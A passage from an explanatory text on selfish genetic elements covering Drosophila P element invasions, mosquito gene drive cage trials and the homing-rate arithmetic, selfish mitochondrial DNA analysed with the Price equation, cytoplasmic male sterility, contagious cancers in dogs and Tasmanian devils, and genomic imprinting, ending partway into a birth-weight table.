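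Dover's point affects what counts as a replicator. A sequence that multiplies by accident may exist in thousands of copies, but its own structure has little to do with how many. A transposon that encodes the enzyme for its own insertion clearly qualifies, because its structure affects how many copies exist. The two replies therefore limit how much of the genome the 1980 argument explains, but neither shows that a transposon has to be useful to spread. Fruit flies provided an example of one that had spread while doing serious damage.

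### The P element invasion

The P element is a DNA transposon about 2,900 DNA letters long. Geneticists discovered it because of hybrid dysgenesis, a syndrome in the offspring of certain crosses of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. When males from recently caught wild strains mated with females from old laboratory stocks, many of the offspring were sterile, with shrunken ovaries or testes, and mutation rates were high. The reverse cross, between wild females and laboratory males, produced normal offspring, although they had inherited the same combination of genes.

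Wild flies had P elements, which the old stocks lacked. In the harmful cross, sperm carried P elements into an egg that had no protection against them. The elements then moved around the genome in the cells that would form the offspring's own eggs and sperm, breaking DNA. The eggs of wild females contained small RNA molecules (piRNAs) that matched the P element's sequence and prevented most of this movement.

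The old stocks lacked P elements because people had caught their ancestors before the element arrived. Hill, Schlötterer and Betancourt (2016), in *Hybrid Dysgenesis in Drosophila simulans Associated with a Rapid Invasion*, date the first known wild *D. melanogaster* with the element to 1954 and report that most wild strains had it by 1974. The element came from *D. willistoni*, a distantly related fly of Central and South America. The two species had not met until *D. melanogaster* reached the Americas, within the past two centuries. No one knows how the DNA crossed between them.

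The P element is active only in the germline, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm. Elsewhere in the body, cells process its RNA differently and make a protein that inhibits transposition. This probably helps the element spread, because jumping in a wing or gut cell would harm the fly without adding any copies to its offspring.

The fly's defence depends on copies of the element itself. Some regions of the genome produce long RNA molecules that the cell cuts into piRNAs. When a P element lands in one of these regions, the fly begins to make piRNAs that match it, and mothers pass them on in their eggs. Hill and colleagues describe these piRNAs as marking the element's RNA for destruction. *On the origin of the P-element invasion in Drosophila simulans* (Wierzbicki, Pianezza and colleagues, 2025) describes them as blocking a processing step that the RNA needs before the cell can use it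 to make the transposing enzyme. Either way, the cell makes little of the enzyme. The defence silences the P element without removing it, and the copies left in the genome slowly accumulate mutations.

### A second invasion

*D. simulans*, a close relative that lives alongside *D. melanogaster* over much of the world, had no P elements for decades. Hill and colleagues later crossed strains collected in different years and found the same one-way sterility. All 35 strains that caused it had the P element, and none of the 98 vulnerable strains did. Another 48 strains resisted the sterility but didn't cause it. All 48 had P element sequence, but 18 had only fragments, which suggests that even a broken copy can provide resistance.

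To find out when the invasion happened, Hill and colleagues tested 631 samples collected between 1984 and 2014. The element was rare in 2006 but present in nearly every sample from 2013 onwards, and it appeared almost simultaneously in Africa, Europe and the Americas. The Portuguese samples, which consisted of DNA taken directly from wild flies, showed the same increase, so it can't be explained just by older laboratory strains losing their elements in captivity.

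P elements invaded *D. simulans* in about seven years, compared with about twenty in *D. melanogaster*. *D. simulans* seems to suffer less sterility for a given number of copies, and its populations mix more. The growing trade in fresh fruit may also have spread flies carrying P elements around the world faster.

Wierzbicki and colleagues asked why the P element had taken so long to reach *D. simulans*. Its copies there differ from the usual *D. melanogaster* version by one DNA letter, so it may have needed that mutation to spread. They injected both versions into flies descended from ones caught in the 1950s and followed populations of 250 flies for about 60 generations. The version without the mutation spread well in *D. simulans*, so the delay probably reflects how rarely DNA passes between the species. The mutation is unusually common in *D. melanogaster* from Tasmania, which makes that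 region the most likely place for the transfer.

In these cages the number of copies rose quickly and then levelled off after 20 to 30 generations, at 10 to 15 per set of chromosomes in *D. simulans* and about 20 in *D. melanogaster*. *Purifying selection shapes the dynamics of P-element invasion in Drosophila simulans populations* attributes part of the pattern in similar experiments to selection against harmful insertions. Host control may not always arise in time. *Experimentally evolving Drosophila erecta populations* followed *D. erecta* for 50 generations and concluded that the species may have failed to establish an effective piRNA defence. An invasion can also fail at the start. In Wierzbicki and colleagues' *D. simulans* cages, the version with the mutation died out within a few generations, although it is the version that spread through the species in the wild. A new element begins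 in a few individuals, so chance can eliminate it even when it is likely to spread on average.

### How much harm an element can do and still spread

An element's average prospects are easiest to calculate if it copies itself to only one place, the same locus on the partner chromosome. Some natural elements do this, in a process called homing. In the germline of a heterozygote, the element's enzyme cuts the partner chromosome, which lacks the element, at that locus, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the chromosome that carries the element.

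Let e be the share of rival copies that homing converts. Half of the heterozygote's eggs or sperm would have had the element anyway, and a share e of the other half now have it too. The total is

1/2 + e/2 = (1 + e)/2

An ordinary allele reaches 1/2, so homing multiplies the element's transmission by 1 + e. If carriers raise w times as many young as other animals, then the number of copies, while the element is rare, multiplies each generation by

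w(1 + e)

The element spreads if this is greater than 1. That is the condition for any driver, 2k(1 − s) > 1, with k = (1 + e)/2 and w = 1 − s.

With perfect conversion (e = 1), the element spreads unless it reduces its carriers' number of young by more than half. With e = 0.9 and w = 0.7, the factor is 1.33, so the element becomes a third more common each generation and about 17 times as common after ten, even though its carriers raise 30% fewer young.

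Growth slows as the element becomes common, because fewer ordinary alleles remain to convert. But if animals with two copies suffer the same 30% loss as those with one, the element still spreads to the whole population. After that, an ordinary allele can't easily return, because it would almost always be in a heterozygote, where homing would convert it 90% of the time.

The formula uses only the fitness of heterozygotes. As with the t haplotype's lethal mutations, damage that appears only in animals with two copies does little to stop the element while it is rare. An element that left heterozygotes healthy but sterilised every female with two copies could spread until most females were sterile.

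P elements don't fit this model because they insert at many sites, so a fly can have dozens. Each copy still reaches only half of the eggs or sperm, but a fly with several independently inherited copies passes on at least one to most of its young (75% with two copies, 97% with five). If each copy produces u new ones per generation, the number of copies grows by a factor of roughly w(1 + u) at first. Unlike e, u can be greater than 1. The number of carriers is more tightly limited, because a carrier can at best pass the element to all of its young instead of half. Even a very active element will therefore die out if its carriers raise fewer than half the normal number of young. New insertions also break more genes, so w falls as copies accumulate, and the piRNA defence eventually brings u close to zero.

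This doubling requires sexual reproduction. The geneticist Donal Hickey made the argument in 1982, describing selfish DNA as a sexually transmitted parasite. Sex brings an element into contact with chromosomes that lack it, and the element can spread by copying itself into them. In a species that reproduces by cloning, all of a carrier's offspring already have the element, so extra copies don't bring it into new lineages. The factor is then w, and any element that harms its carriers declines unless it can move between organisms some other way. Matthew Goddard, Duncan Greig and Austin Burt tested this in yeast in 2001. A natural homing element rose from about a fifth of the population to more than half in four generations of outcrossing, but did not increase in populations that inbred.

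### Mosquitoes in cages

In 2003 Burt proposed using homing elements against insects that carry disease. A laboratory could build an element that disrupts a gene needed for female fertility and release it in a few mosquitoes, and the element would spread until the population collapsed. Engineered elements of this kind are called gene drives. Researchers can use them to test the arithmetic unusually directly, by measuring e and w in single crosses and then watching what happens in a population.

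Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues (2018), in *A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex causes complete population suppression*, did this with *Anopheles gambiae*, the main malaria mosquito in Africa. Their drive disrupts the female version of *doublesex*, a gene that controls sexual development. Females with two disrupted copies are sterile and cannot bite, while males are unaffected. Heterozygous males passed the drive to 95.9% of their young and heterozygous females to 99.4%, which corresponds to e of about 0.92 and 0.99. The males had normal fertility, but the females produced only about half as many larvae as ordinary females, probably because the drive was also active in some of their body cells. Averaging the two sexes gives

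(1 × 1.92 + 0.498 × 1.99)/2 ≈ 1.45

so a rare drive should at first grow by nearly half each generation.

Kyrou and colleagues stocked each of two cages with 300 ordinary females, 150 ordinary males and 150 heterozygous males, so a quarter of the mosquitoes were carriers. In each generation they counted all the eggs and chose 650 at random to start the next generation. After three generations, about 69% of the mosquitoes in both cages were carriers.

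The average of 1.45 is too crude to predict that figure because carrier females had 22% of normal fertility if they inherited the drive from their fathers, but 65% if they inherited it from their mothers. Only males had introduced the drive, so at first all carrier females had the lower fertility. A hand calculation using the measured rates for each generation gives 48%, then 55%, then 64% carriers, a little below the observed share.

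The cages then diverged. In one, every mosquito had the drive by generation 7, and generation 8 laid no eggs. In the other, the share of carriers stayed between 65 and 70% for several generations before reaching 100% in generation 11, and the population collapsed in generation 12. Both outcomes fell within the range of the simulations, and chance alone could produce this difference in populations of this size.

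The small cages were easy places to live, and all the mosquitoes in them were the same age. Hammond, Pollegioni and colleagues (2021), in *Gene-drive suppression of mosquito populations in large cages*, repeated the test in enclosures about 300 times larger, where generations overlapped and the mosquitoes could swarm and search for places to rest. They introduced the drive into four cages and left two as controls. All four treated populations died out between 245 and 311 days after release, while the controls kept laying eggs. For much of the year, egg counts in the treated cages showed little sign of the drive. They fell clearly only after the drive had spread to more than 90% of all copies of the gene, as expected if most of the harm requires two copies.

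### Resistance, and drives that stop

An earlier drive, aimed at a different fertility gene, had failed in cages. According to *Second WIN International Conference*, a report of a 2018 meeting on mosquito control, it spread as predicted for four generations but was being lost from generation 8. When a drive cuts a chromosome, the cell sometimes rejoins the broken ends without copying the drive across. This can add or delete a few DNA letters, so that the drive's enzyme no longer recognises the site. If the altered gene still works, the drive has created a resistant allele, which it cannot convert. Against that allele e is zero, so the drive's factor falls from w(1 + e) to w. The resistant allele also has a large advantage because females that carry it remain fertile while others become sterile. Kyrou and colleagues report that such alleles were detectable by the second generation of the earlier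 experiment.

Resistance to the t haplotype would have to wait for a rare mutation, but a homing drive can produce resistance mutations at its own target site whenever a cell misrepairs the cut. The later drive targets a stretch of *doublesex* that hardly varies among related mosquitoes, presumably because almost any change there ruins the gene. Mutations appeared in both the small and large cages, but none preserved the gene's function and none spread. Kyrou and colleagues caution that resistance could still arise at this site. A wild population contains vastly more mosquitoes than a cage, and a single mutation that preserves the gene's function could be enough for resistance to spread.

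Wild mosquitoes are also spread across a landscape, and *Anopheles homing suppression drive candidates exhibit unexpected performance differences in simulations* modelled two cage-tested drives in such populations. One drive combined homing with a second mechanism that produced extra males. It suppressed the simulated populations less well than the simpler drive and often failed to eliminate them, although its designers had regarded it as an improvement. Success in a cage therefore doesn't show which drive would work best in the wild.

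Some gene drives are designed to fall just short of the condition for spread. *A male-drive female-sterile system for the self-limited control of the malaria mosquito* describes a construct that nearly all of a male's offspring inherit, but that makes the daughters sterile. Averaged over the sexes, w is one half, and e is nearly 1, so w(1 + e) is just under 1. Each carrier male leaves about one carrier son, and the construct fades unless people keep releasing carrier males.

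### Plans for release

No one had released a gene-drive mosquito into the wild by April 2026. According to *Inside the science* (2026), a statement from Target Malaria, the research consortium behind much of this work, all current studies take place in contained laboratories in Europe and the United States. Athman (2026) reports in *Can gene drive technology help Uganda defeat malaria?* that Jonathan Kayondo, who leads the consortium's work in Uganda, hopes for field trials in an African country by 2030.

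It is also uncertain whether governments will permit gene drive releases. Regulators in Burkina Faso approved a release of genetically modified mosquitoes that had no gene drive, and Target Malaria carried out a small release on 11 August 2025. A week later the authorities ordered the team to suspend its work, and on 22 August the government ended the project. In October, members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature rejected a moratorium on releasing engineered species, according to Grist. They instead adopted a policy of deciding case by case, which IUCN (2025) describes as neither supporting nor opposing the technology.

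Transmission Zero, a Tanzanian and British programme, aims to change mosquitoes rather than eliminate them. Its researchers have engineered a local strain that makes antimalarial molecules originally found in frogs and honeybees. *Gene drive capable mosquitoes suppress patient derived malaria* reports that the strain strongly inhibits parasites taken from infected children. The strain's gene drive works only when a second strain supplies the DNA-cutting enzyme.

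Keeping the two parts separate has a practical use. The antimalarial change also shortens the mosquito's life, so without a drive its factor is w, which is below 1, and selection should remove it. Dunning's *Mosquito modification programme aiming to eliminate malaria receives US$15m* describes a plan to test the change alone first, so that a faulty version would die out, and to add the drive later. The first trials could have started in early 2027 under that plan. But in June 2026 the project's lead scientist in Tanzania estimated that it would be five to seven years before a release could be considered, with Ukerewe Island as the likely pilot site, according to allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026).

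### Elements that became useful

Some transposable elements also benefit their hosts. Chromosomes get shorter each time a cell divides, and most animals rebuild the ends with an enzyme called telomerase. Fruit flies have lost telomerase. Instead, retrotransposons replace the missing DNA by inserting copies of themselves at the chromosome ends.

The human immune system depends on a transposable element that has changed more thoroughly. A developing B cell builds its antibody gene by joining segments drawn from several sets, so different cells make different antibodies. Two proteins, RAG1 and RAG2, cut the DNA beside these segments at short signal sequences. The signals resemble the ends of a DNA transposon, and the proteins cut there much as a transposon's enzyme does. In 1998 researchers showed that the two proteins can still insert the cut piece into other DNA in a test tube. In 2016 another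 group found a transposon in lancelets, small fish-like relatives of the vertebrates, that contains versions of the RAG1 and RAG2 genes between ends that resemble the same signals.

The ancestral transposon's later role in making antibodies had no part in its spread. Its descendants, the *RAG* genes, now stay in one place and pass to half of a heterozygote's offspring, like ordinary genes, so they can last only by helping their carriers. If both copies of either gene are defective, a child has almost no B or T cells and usually dies of infections in infancy without a transplant.

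## Defective mitochondria and contagious tumours

Genes in the nucleus go through meiosis, which normally shares them out fairly, but the DNA in mitochondria does not. Mitochondria supply a cell with most of its energy, and in most animals their small genome includes the same 13 protein-coding genes. The nucleus supplies the proteins and building blocks for copying this genome. According to *The conflict within* (Dubie, Caraway and colleagues, 2019), a cell can have from one to hundreds of thousands of mitochondria, each of which can hold several copies of the genome.

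A mutation in one copy of a cell's mitochondrial DNA leaves the cell with a mixture of mutant and normal copies, called heteroplasmy. This DNA can replicate at any time, not just when the cell divides, and some copies may replicate more often than others. A defective genome that replicates faster than the working ones can become common in a cell even if this leaves the cell short of energy.

Selection inside the cell often fails to stop defective mitochondrial DNA from spreading because defective and working copies share the consequences. *Friend turned foe* points out that when defective copies reduce a cell's respiration, the shortage may affect all its mitochondrial DNA. Animals can also tolerate a large share of defective copies. Dubie and colleagues put the usual threshold for visible effects at 60% or more, though it varies a good deal. A defective genome can therefore multiply for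 some time before it does its carrier much harm.

### The Price equation

The American scientist George Price published an equation in 1970 that separates selection between carriers from changes inside them. For hosts with mixed mitochondria, let z be the share of defective copies in a host and w the number of offspring it leaves. Let Δz be the average share in its offspring minus its own share. A bar marks an average over all hosts. From one generation to the next, the average share of defective copies changes by

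Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The first term measures selection between hosts. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of offspring number and defective share, which is negative if hosts with a larger defective share leave fewer offspring. The second term is the average change in that share inside hosts, where E means an average that weights each host by its number of offspring.

Suppose that one host has 20% defective copies and leaves 10 offspring, while another has 60% and leaves 6. In both families the offspring's share is 10 percentage points higher than the parent's. The average share starts at 40%, and the average number of offspring is 8. The covariance is the average of the products minus the product of the averages:

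(10 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.6)/2 − 8 × 0.4 = −0.4

Dividing by 8 gives −0.05, so selection between hosts lowers the average by 5 points. The second term is

(10 × 0.1 + 6 × 0.1)/2 ÷ 8 = 0.1

so growth inside hosts raises it by 10 points. The average moves from 40% to 45%. Counting the offspring directly gives the same answer, because ten with 30% and six with 70% average 45%.

If the second host had left only 2 offspring, selection between hosts would have lowered the average by about 13 points, and the defective share would have fallen to about 37%. The first term also depends on how much the hosts differ in their defective share. If both had started at 40%, the term would have been zero however harmful the defective copies were, because neither host would have had an advantage. Such differences arise partly by chance, since each egg receives only a sample of its mother's mitochondrial DNA and siblings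 can inherit quite different shares.

The equation always holds because it follows from the definitions of average and covariance, but it doesn't identify causes. *Beyond formal equivalence* warns that the two terms do not by themselves show at which level selection acts. A herd with many swift deer may leave more young than a herd with few simply because swift deer escape more often, even though the herd itself makes no difference. When the carriers are groups of animals, *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* nevertheless formally defines group selection as the first term. *Price's equation made clear* argues that kin selection and group selection are two ways of describing the same process, since both can be derived from the equation.

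The levels of selection are easier to tell apart in mitochondria. Worms with a well-studied defective mitochondrial genome have more mitochondrial DNA in total than other worms, but they have fewer offspring. Their poor reproduction therefore can't be just the sum of how well their mitochondrial genomes replicate.

### What happens in small populations

Selection between hosts is weak in a small population because chance largely determines which hosts reproduce. Competition among mitochondria inside each host is no weaker, so defective mitochondria should do best in small populations.

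Biologists tested this in 2002 with baker's yeast, which can live without respiration by fermenting sugar. They built strains whose cells had both normal mitochondrial DNA and mutant DNA that destroys the ability to respire, and kept cultures at different effective population sizes. The inability to respire evolved only in the small populations. For comparison, the researchers followed mitochondrial mutations that make yeast resistant to an antibiotic, and these did not tend to become more or less common at any population size. A small population was therefore not enough to make a mitochondrial mutation spread, and the mutation also had to have an advantage inside the cell.

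Few new mutations seem to help a mitochondrial genome spread. *Rapid evolution of cheating mitochondrial genomes in small yeast populations* (2013) reports that fast-spreading genomes were rare in a large sample of spontaneous yeast mutants that couldn't respire. They did evolve when the researchers forced the yeast to outcross, even though repeated reductions in population size limited both the supply of mutations and the strength of selection. Yeast inherits mitochondria from both parents, so sex helps fast-replicating mitochondrial genomes reach new lineages, just as it helps transposable elements.

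Population size matters for animal mitochondria too, although animals usually inherit them only from the mother. In *Selfish Mitochondrial DNA Proliferates and Diversifies in Small, but not Large, Experimental Populations*, Phillips, Coleman-Hulbert and colleagues (2015) studied the roundworm *Caenorhabditis briggsae*. Many wild strains carry some mitochondrial genomes that lack nearly 900 DNA letters, including part of a gene needed for respiration. These shorter genomes gain about 1% per generation on the intact ones. Phillips and colleagues kept six strains at population sizes of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, with five replicates of each, for up to 50 generations.

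Among these 120 lineages, the smallest populations were the most likely to accumulate high levels of the deletion. In some populations of 1,000 worms, its level fell. Nine other deletions increased and persisted almost exclusively in small populations. The strains differed in how vulnerable they were. The common deletion forms between two stretches of 21 letters that are identical in some strains but differ by two letters in others, which seems to make the deletion less likely. This protection is in the mitochondrial DNA itself, unlike the suppressors elsewhere in the genome that restrain some drivers.

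Dubie and colleagues examined a deletion that arose spontaneously in a line of the related worm *C. elegans* bred from a single worm in each generation. The deletion had reached 96% of the line's mitochondrial genomes. To exclude the effects of other mutations, they used 15 generations of crosses to put the mitochondria into worms with a normal nuclear genome. These worms still produced 65% fewer offspring than normal worms, and their competitive fitness was 52% lower.

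Worms carrying the deletion disappeared within a few generations when they lived and competed with normal worms. In large populations made up entirely of carriers, the average share of defective copies fell slowly, because worms with smaller shares reproduced better. When the researchers went back to breeding from one worm per generation, the share rose.

Dubie, Katju and Bergthorsson (2024) report in *Dissecting the sequential evolution of a selfish mitochondrial genome in Caenorhabditis elegans* that the defective genome also acquired three more mutations in another gene while it was spreading. It could accumulate them because mothers pass mitochondrial DNA to their offspring, so a lineage of defective copies can outlast any one worm.

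### Measuring selection at both levels

Biologists have measured both terms of the Price equation for another *C. elegans* deletion, uaDf5. It removes about 3,100 DNA letters, including all or part of four protein-coding genes. Gitschlag, Kirby and colleagues (2016), in *Homeostatic Responses Regulate Selfish Mitochondrial Genome Dynamics in C. elegans*, found that uaDf5 copies add to the normal mitochondrial genomes rather than replacing them. They suggested that the worm regulates how many mitochondrial genomes it has, and that the defective copies escape this control.

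The worm's response to damage makes the problem worse. Faulty mitochondria switch on genes that repair proteins and make more mitochondria. This ought to restore the energy supply, but it also produces more copies of the defective genome. Disabling part of this response lowered the share of uaDf5.

Gitschlag, Tate and Patel (2020), in *Nutrient status shapes selfish mitochondrial genome dynamics across different levels of selection*, then measured selection inside worms and between worms separately. To measure selection inside worms, they kept 30 families apart to prevent competition between them, and compared each mother with her offspring at several ages. Embryos had a smaller share of uaDf5 than their mothers, which suggests that some process removes defective copies or favours working ones as eggs form. The share then rose as the worms grew, and adult offspring had a larger share on average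 than their mothers. The increase was smaller when the mother's share was already large, and disappeared as the share approached 75 to 80%.

To measure selection between worms, the researchers kept carriers and normal worms on the same plates for ten generations, in eight replicate populations. Carriers became rarer in all eight. In other populations, which consisted only of carriers, the share of uaDf5 stayed near 60%. They divided the share of uaDf5 in the mixed populations by its share in the carrier-only ones. This removed the effect of changes inside worms and left the effect of carriers having fewer offspring. The researchers propose that selection within worms and selection between worms balance near 60%, which would explain how the deletion has persisted for many generations in the laboratory.

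The balance depends on food. Gitschlag and colleagues raised worms on killed bacteria, at normal strength or diluted a hundredfold. With plenty of food, the share of uaDf5 fell between mother and embryo, then recovered as the offspring grew. With little food, neither change occurred, and adults ended up with a smaller share than well-fed adults did. Well-fed worms can build larger germlines, which require more mitochondrial DNA and so give uaDf5 more opportunities to multiply.

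However, more replication alone did not raise the share of uaDf5. In worms that lacked DAF-16, a protein that helps the animal cope with stress, extra food still raised the total number of mitochondrial genomes but not the share that were uaDf5. DAF-16 also affected selection between worms. Scarce food made carriers of uaDf5 disappear faster only if the worms lacked this protein. A gene that helps worms survive hunger therefore also helps uaDf5 persist, both by letting it multiply inside them and by reducing the disadvantage of carrying it.

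Some defective genomes persist without a balance of this kind. Gitschlag, Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple distinct evolutionary mechanisms govern the dynamics of selfish mitochondrial genomes*, applied a similar method to many mutant genomes in *C. elegans*. Some spread strongly inside worms and persisted despite the harm they did. Others largely escaped selection between worms. Flick (2024), in *Mitochondrial DNA Evolution*, explains that this second group has a small advantage over the normal genome while rare but loses to it once common, so its frequency can stabilise inside each worm even if all the worms reproduce equally well.

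Selection inside cells can also favour working copies of mitochondrial DNA. In recent yeast experiments, some genomes with deletions disappeared faster than slow growth or low copy number could explain. The energy supply was lower next to the defective genomes, so a cell might be able to distinguish them from working ones. There is less evidence for opposing levels of selection outside the laboratory, but *Inheritance bias of deletion-harbouring mtDNA in yeast* cites a possible case in Australian starlings, where one of two mitochondrial variants had a moderate advantage inside cells and reduced the bird's fitness.

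### Plants that lose their pollen

Mitochondrial genes can harm a carrier even when the mitochondria inside it aren't competing. Most flowering plants produce both pollen and seeds, but usually pass on their mitochondria only through the egg. A mitochondrial gene that stops a plant from making working pollen therefore doesn't reduce its own transmission, and it spreads if the plant makes even slightly more seeds as a result. Botanists call this kind of pollen failure cytoplasmic male sterility. *Research and Development Strategies for Hybrid japonica Rice* reports that it occurs in more than 200 plant species.

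Suppose an ordinary plant makes 10 seeds and its pollen fertilises another 10 on other plants. A male-sterile plant uses the resources it saves to make an 11th seed. A mitochondrial gene is passed to all the seeds the plant makes but to none that its pollen fertilises, so sterility raises its copies from 10 to 11. A nuclear gene present in one copy is passed to half of the seeds in both groups, so sterility reduces its copies from 10 to 5.5.

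The mitochondrial gene's whole gain can appear in the first term of the Price equation. All the mitochondria in the plant may have the sterility gene, so its share inside the plant need not change. Only the plant's seeds count as offspring for a mitochondrial gene, while the offspring that the plant fathers also count for a nuclear gene. Gardner and Úbeda would class this as a destination conflict.

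Selection favours nuclear genes that restore pollen, and their advantage grows as male-sterile plants become more common. If half the plants in the example were sterile and every seed still got pollen, each pollen-producing plant would father about 21 seeds instead of 10. A nuclear gene that restored a sterile plant's pollen would then pass on about 15.5 copies instead of 5.5, even if the plant made one seed fewer.

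The sterility genes are often patchworks of ordinary mitochondrial genes joined to unrelated sequence. *Comparative genomic analysis of the compound Brassica napus Rf locus* describes their products as inner-membrane proteins that probably impair the mitochondrion's function. Many restorer genes make proteins that stop the sterility gene's RNA from accumulating, and each type of sterility has its own restorers. A species in which every plant has the right restorer looks healthy, and breeders may discover the sterility gene only when they cross the plants with a distant relative that lacks the restorer.

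Mutations that restore pollen in male-sterile plants can also be harmful. In one type of male-sterile maize, many of these mutations kill seeds that inherit two copies. *Mutations in nuclear genes encoding mitochondrial ribosome proteins restore pollen fertility* traced two of them to genes for parts of the mitochondrial ribosome, which makes proteins inside mitochondria. The mutations lower the amount of mitochondrial proteins in the pollen, but the pollen still works. In plants with normal mitochondria, however, pollen with either mutation was less successful than pollen without it. *A Cryptic Cytoplasmic Male Sterility Unveils a Possible Gynodioecious Past* reviews models in which harmful effects like these could help to explain why some species remain a mixture of male-sterile plants and plants that make both pollen and seeds.

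### Tumours that outlive their hosts

The cells of an animal's body also form a population, but selection among them normally has little to act on, because they all descend from one fertilised egg and have nearly the same genes. Their relatedness, r in Hamilton's rule, is close to 1. A skin cell leaves no descendants in the next generation, but by helping the body it helps the eggs or sperm, which carry copies of its genes.

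If a mutation makes a cell divide more often or survive when it would normally die, that cell's descendants become more common, and further mutations in them can have the same effect. A tumour can evolve this way over years, becoming better at growing and at escaping the immune system. This within-carrier selection can kill the carrier.

But an ordinary tumour dies with its host. The host's children develop from eggs or sperm, which don't descend from the tumour, so they inherit none of its mutations. The change from parent to offspring, Δz, is therefore zero for these mutations, however strong selection was inside the parent. A tumour in another host has to start again from normal cells. Inherited defences against cancer, however, can improve over many generations, because animals with better defences tend to leave more young.

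Tumours can escape this limit if their cells move to new hosts, but this almost never happens in humans. *The devil is in the details* (Storfer, Hohenlohe and colleagues, 2018) mentions a few cases in transplant patients with suppressed immune systems and a small number in which a mother's cancer reached her fetus. The immune system usually destroys cells from another individual, and tumour cells seldom have a route from one body to another.

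Dogs have a tumour that spreads mainly through mating. It arose in one dog or wolf more than 10,000 years ago, according to *The role of MHC genes in contagious cancer*, and now occurs on every inhabited continent. The cells in today's tumours descend from that animal's cells rather than from those of the dogs they grow in. *Open questions* suggests that cells pass between dogs more easily because dogs often stay joined for a long time after mating.

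Tasmanian devils, meat-eating marsupials that often bite one another, have two contagious cancers, called DFT1 and DFT2. Both cause tumours on the face and in the mouth, and bites transfer living tumour cells. Researchers first saw DFT1 in 1996, and *The Origins and Vulnerabilities of Two Transmissible Cancers in Tasmanian Devils* traces it to a single female. Researchers discovered DFT2 in 2014, and it probably came from a male. The two cancers arose separately, so cancer has become contagious at least twice in this species.

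*Genome Sequencing and Analysis of the Tasmanian Devil and Its Transmissible Cancer* describes DFT1 as having acquired adaptations for transmission between hosts. Its cells display very few of the surface proteins that would normally mark them as foreign, which helps it spread. This trait may not have evolved for transmission, though. Ordinary tumours often lose the same proteins, which helps them escape their own host's immune system, so DFT1 could have lost them in the first devil. Once a tumour is spreading, however, any mutation that improves its transmission can persist after the host dies and combine with later ones. Harmful adaptations can build up over many hosts only if they pass from one host to another.

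The route of transmission also affects how much harm selection allows. A worm's mitochondrial DNA reaches new hosts only through her eggs, so a defective genome that sterilised every worm it entered would disappear. A contagious tumour can spread without its host reproducing, so even a fatal one can persist if each affected animal infects, on average, more than one other before it dies. DFT1 has greatly reduced the devil population and could drive the species extinct. DFT1 would then die out too, unless it had spread to another species. At least one contagious cancer has moved between species. It spreads among golden carpet shell clams, probably through seawater, but originated in a different species of clam.

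## Genes from the mother and genes from the father

The conflicting genes in the cases so far differed in DNA sequence or in how they reached the next generation. Two copies of one gene in the same nucleus can also conflict, even if their sequences are identical, because one came from the mother and the other from the father.

Mammals use both copies of most genes. For a small minority, they use only or mainly one parent's copy, which is the father's for some genes and the mother's for others. Biologists call this genomic imprinting. While eggs and sperm develop, enzymes attach small chemical tags to the DNA near certain genes, in different places in females and males, and these tags determine which copy works in the offspring. When the offspring makes its own eggs or sperm, its cells remove the old tags and add new ones that match its own sex. A male who inherits an inactive copy from his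 mother can therefore pass it on as an active one.

Biologists discovered imprinting in the 1980s, after finding that mouse embryos with two sets of chromosomes from the same parent did not develop normally. *Evolutionary lineage-specific genomic imprinting at the ZNF791 locus* (2025) reports more than 200 imprinted genes in mice and a similar number in humans, with only 63 in common.

An animal with two working copies of a gene has a spare if one is defective, but imprinting silences one copy and so removes the spare. *Empirical testing of hypotheses about the evolution of genomic imprinting in mammals* argues that any explanation of imprinting has to include a benefit large enough to outweigh this loss, and also account for why most genes are not imprinted.

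### The kinship theory

The most widely accepted explanation is David Haig's kinship theory, which applies Hamilton's rule separately to the gene copies inherited from each parent. In a mouse pup whose mother's other young all have different fathers, a gene has a 1/2 chance of having come from the mother and, if it did, a 1/2 chance of being in any given half-sibling, so its relatedness to the half-sibling is 1/4. Trivers points out in *Genetic conflict within the individual* that this figure is an average of the relatedness for a copy that came from the mother, which is 1/2, and for a copy that came from the father, which is 0.

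Suppose that the pup can take extra food from its mother. This raises its own chance of survival by 10 percentage points, but lowers the chances of its half-siblings by a total of 30 points. For the copy from the mother, the change in inclusive fitness is

10 − 30 × 1/2 = −5

and for the copy from the father it is

10 − 30 × 0 = +10

Selection therefore favours greater demand through genes from the father and restraint through genes from the mother.

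The size of the conflict depends on how females mate. If a share p of the mother's other young have the same father as the pup, the pup's relatedness to her other young is p/2 through its father and 1/2 through its mother. Under strict lifelong monogamy, p is 1 and the conflict disappears. In the Zurich barn, nearly half of the litters had more than one father, and a female's later litters could have other fathers.

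Two North American species of deer mice provide a rough test, because females of one species usually mate with a single male and females of the other mate with several. A father from the promiscuous species should pass on genes that promote more growth than the genes of a mother from the monogamous species have evolved to counteract. Hybrids are unusually large when the father belongs to the promiscuous species, and unusually small when the mother does.

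A gene copy can respond to which parent it came from only if something in the cell indicates that parent. Most genes need a chemical tag for this, but a gene on a male's X chromosome does not, because a male always gets his X from his mother. Gardner and Úbeda compare such a gene with an ordinary one. In a population where females are highly promiscuous, the X-linked gene's relatedness to the male's maternal siblings is 1/2 and the ordinary gene's is 1/4. If the male gave up one offspring so that these siblings had three more, the X-linked gene would gain (3 × 1/2 − 1 = 0.5) and the ordinary gene would lose (3 × 1/4 − 1 = −0.25).

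According to *Regulatory links between imprinted genes*, the kinship theory predicts that when different total outputs are best for the two copies of a gene, one copy will fall completely silent and the other will produce the amount that is best for it. Suppose a gene promotes growth, and a total output of 10 units would be best for the copy from the father and 6 for the copy from the mother. If each copy produces 4 at first, the total of 8 is too low for the father's copy and too high for the mother's, so selection raises the output of copies from fathers and lowers the output of copies from mothers. Once the mother's copy produces nothing, it can go no lower, and the father's copy settles at 10. For a gene that limits growth, the father's copy should be the silent one.

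### *Igf2* and *Igf2r*

The best-studied example is a pair of mouse genes that biologists found in 1991 to be imprinted. *Igf2* makes a growth factor, IGF-II, that causes cells in the fetus to divide. In most tissues only the father's copy is active. *Igf2r* makes a receptor that captures IGF-II and carries it to the compartment where the cell digests waste. Only the mother's copy is active.

Researchers have deleted *Igf2* and *Igf2r* in mice, separately and together. *Phenotypes associated with this allele*, a record in the Mouse Genome Informatics database, gives birth weights for mice without *Igf2r* and for mice with combined deletions. The database has a matching record for *Igf2*.

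| Deleted gene | Parent who passed on the deletion | Birth weight (% of normal) |
|---|---|---|
| *Igf2* | Father | 61.5 |
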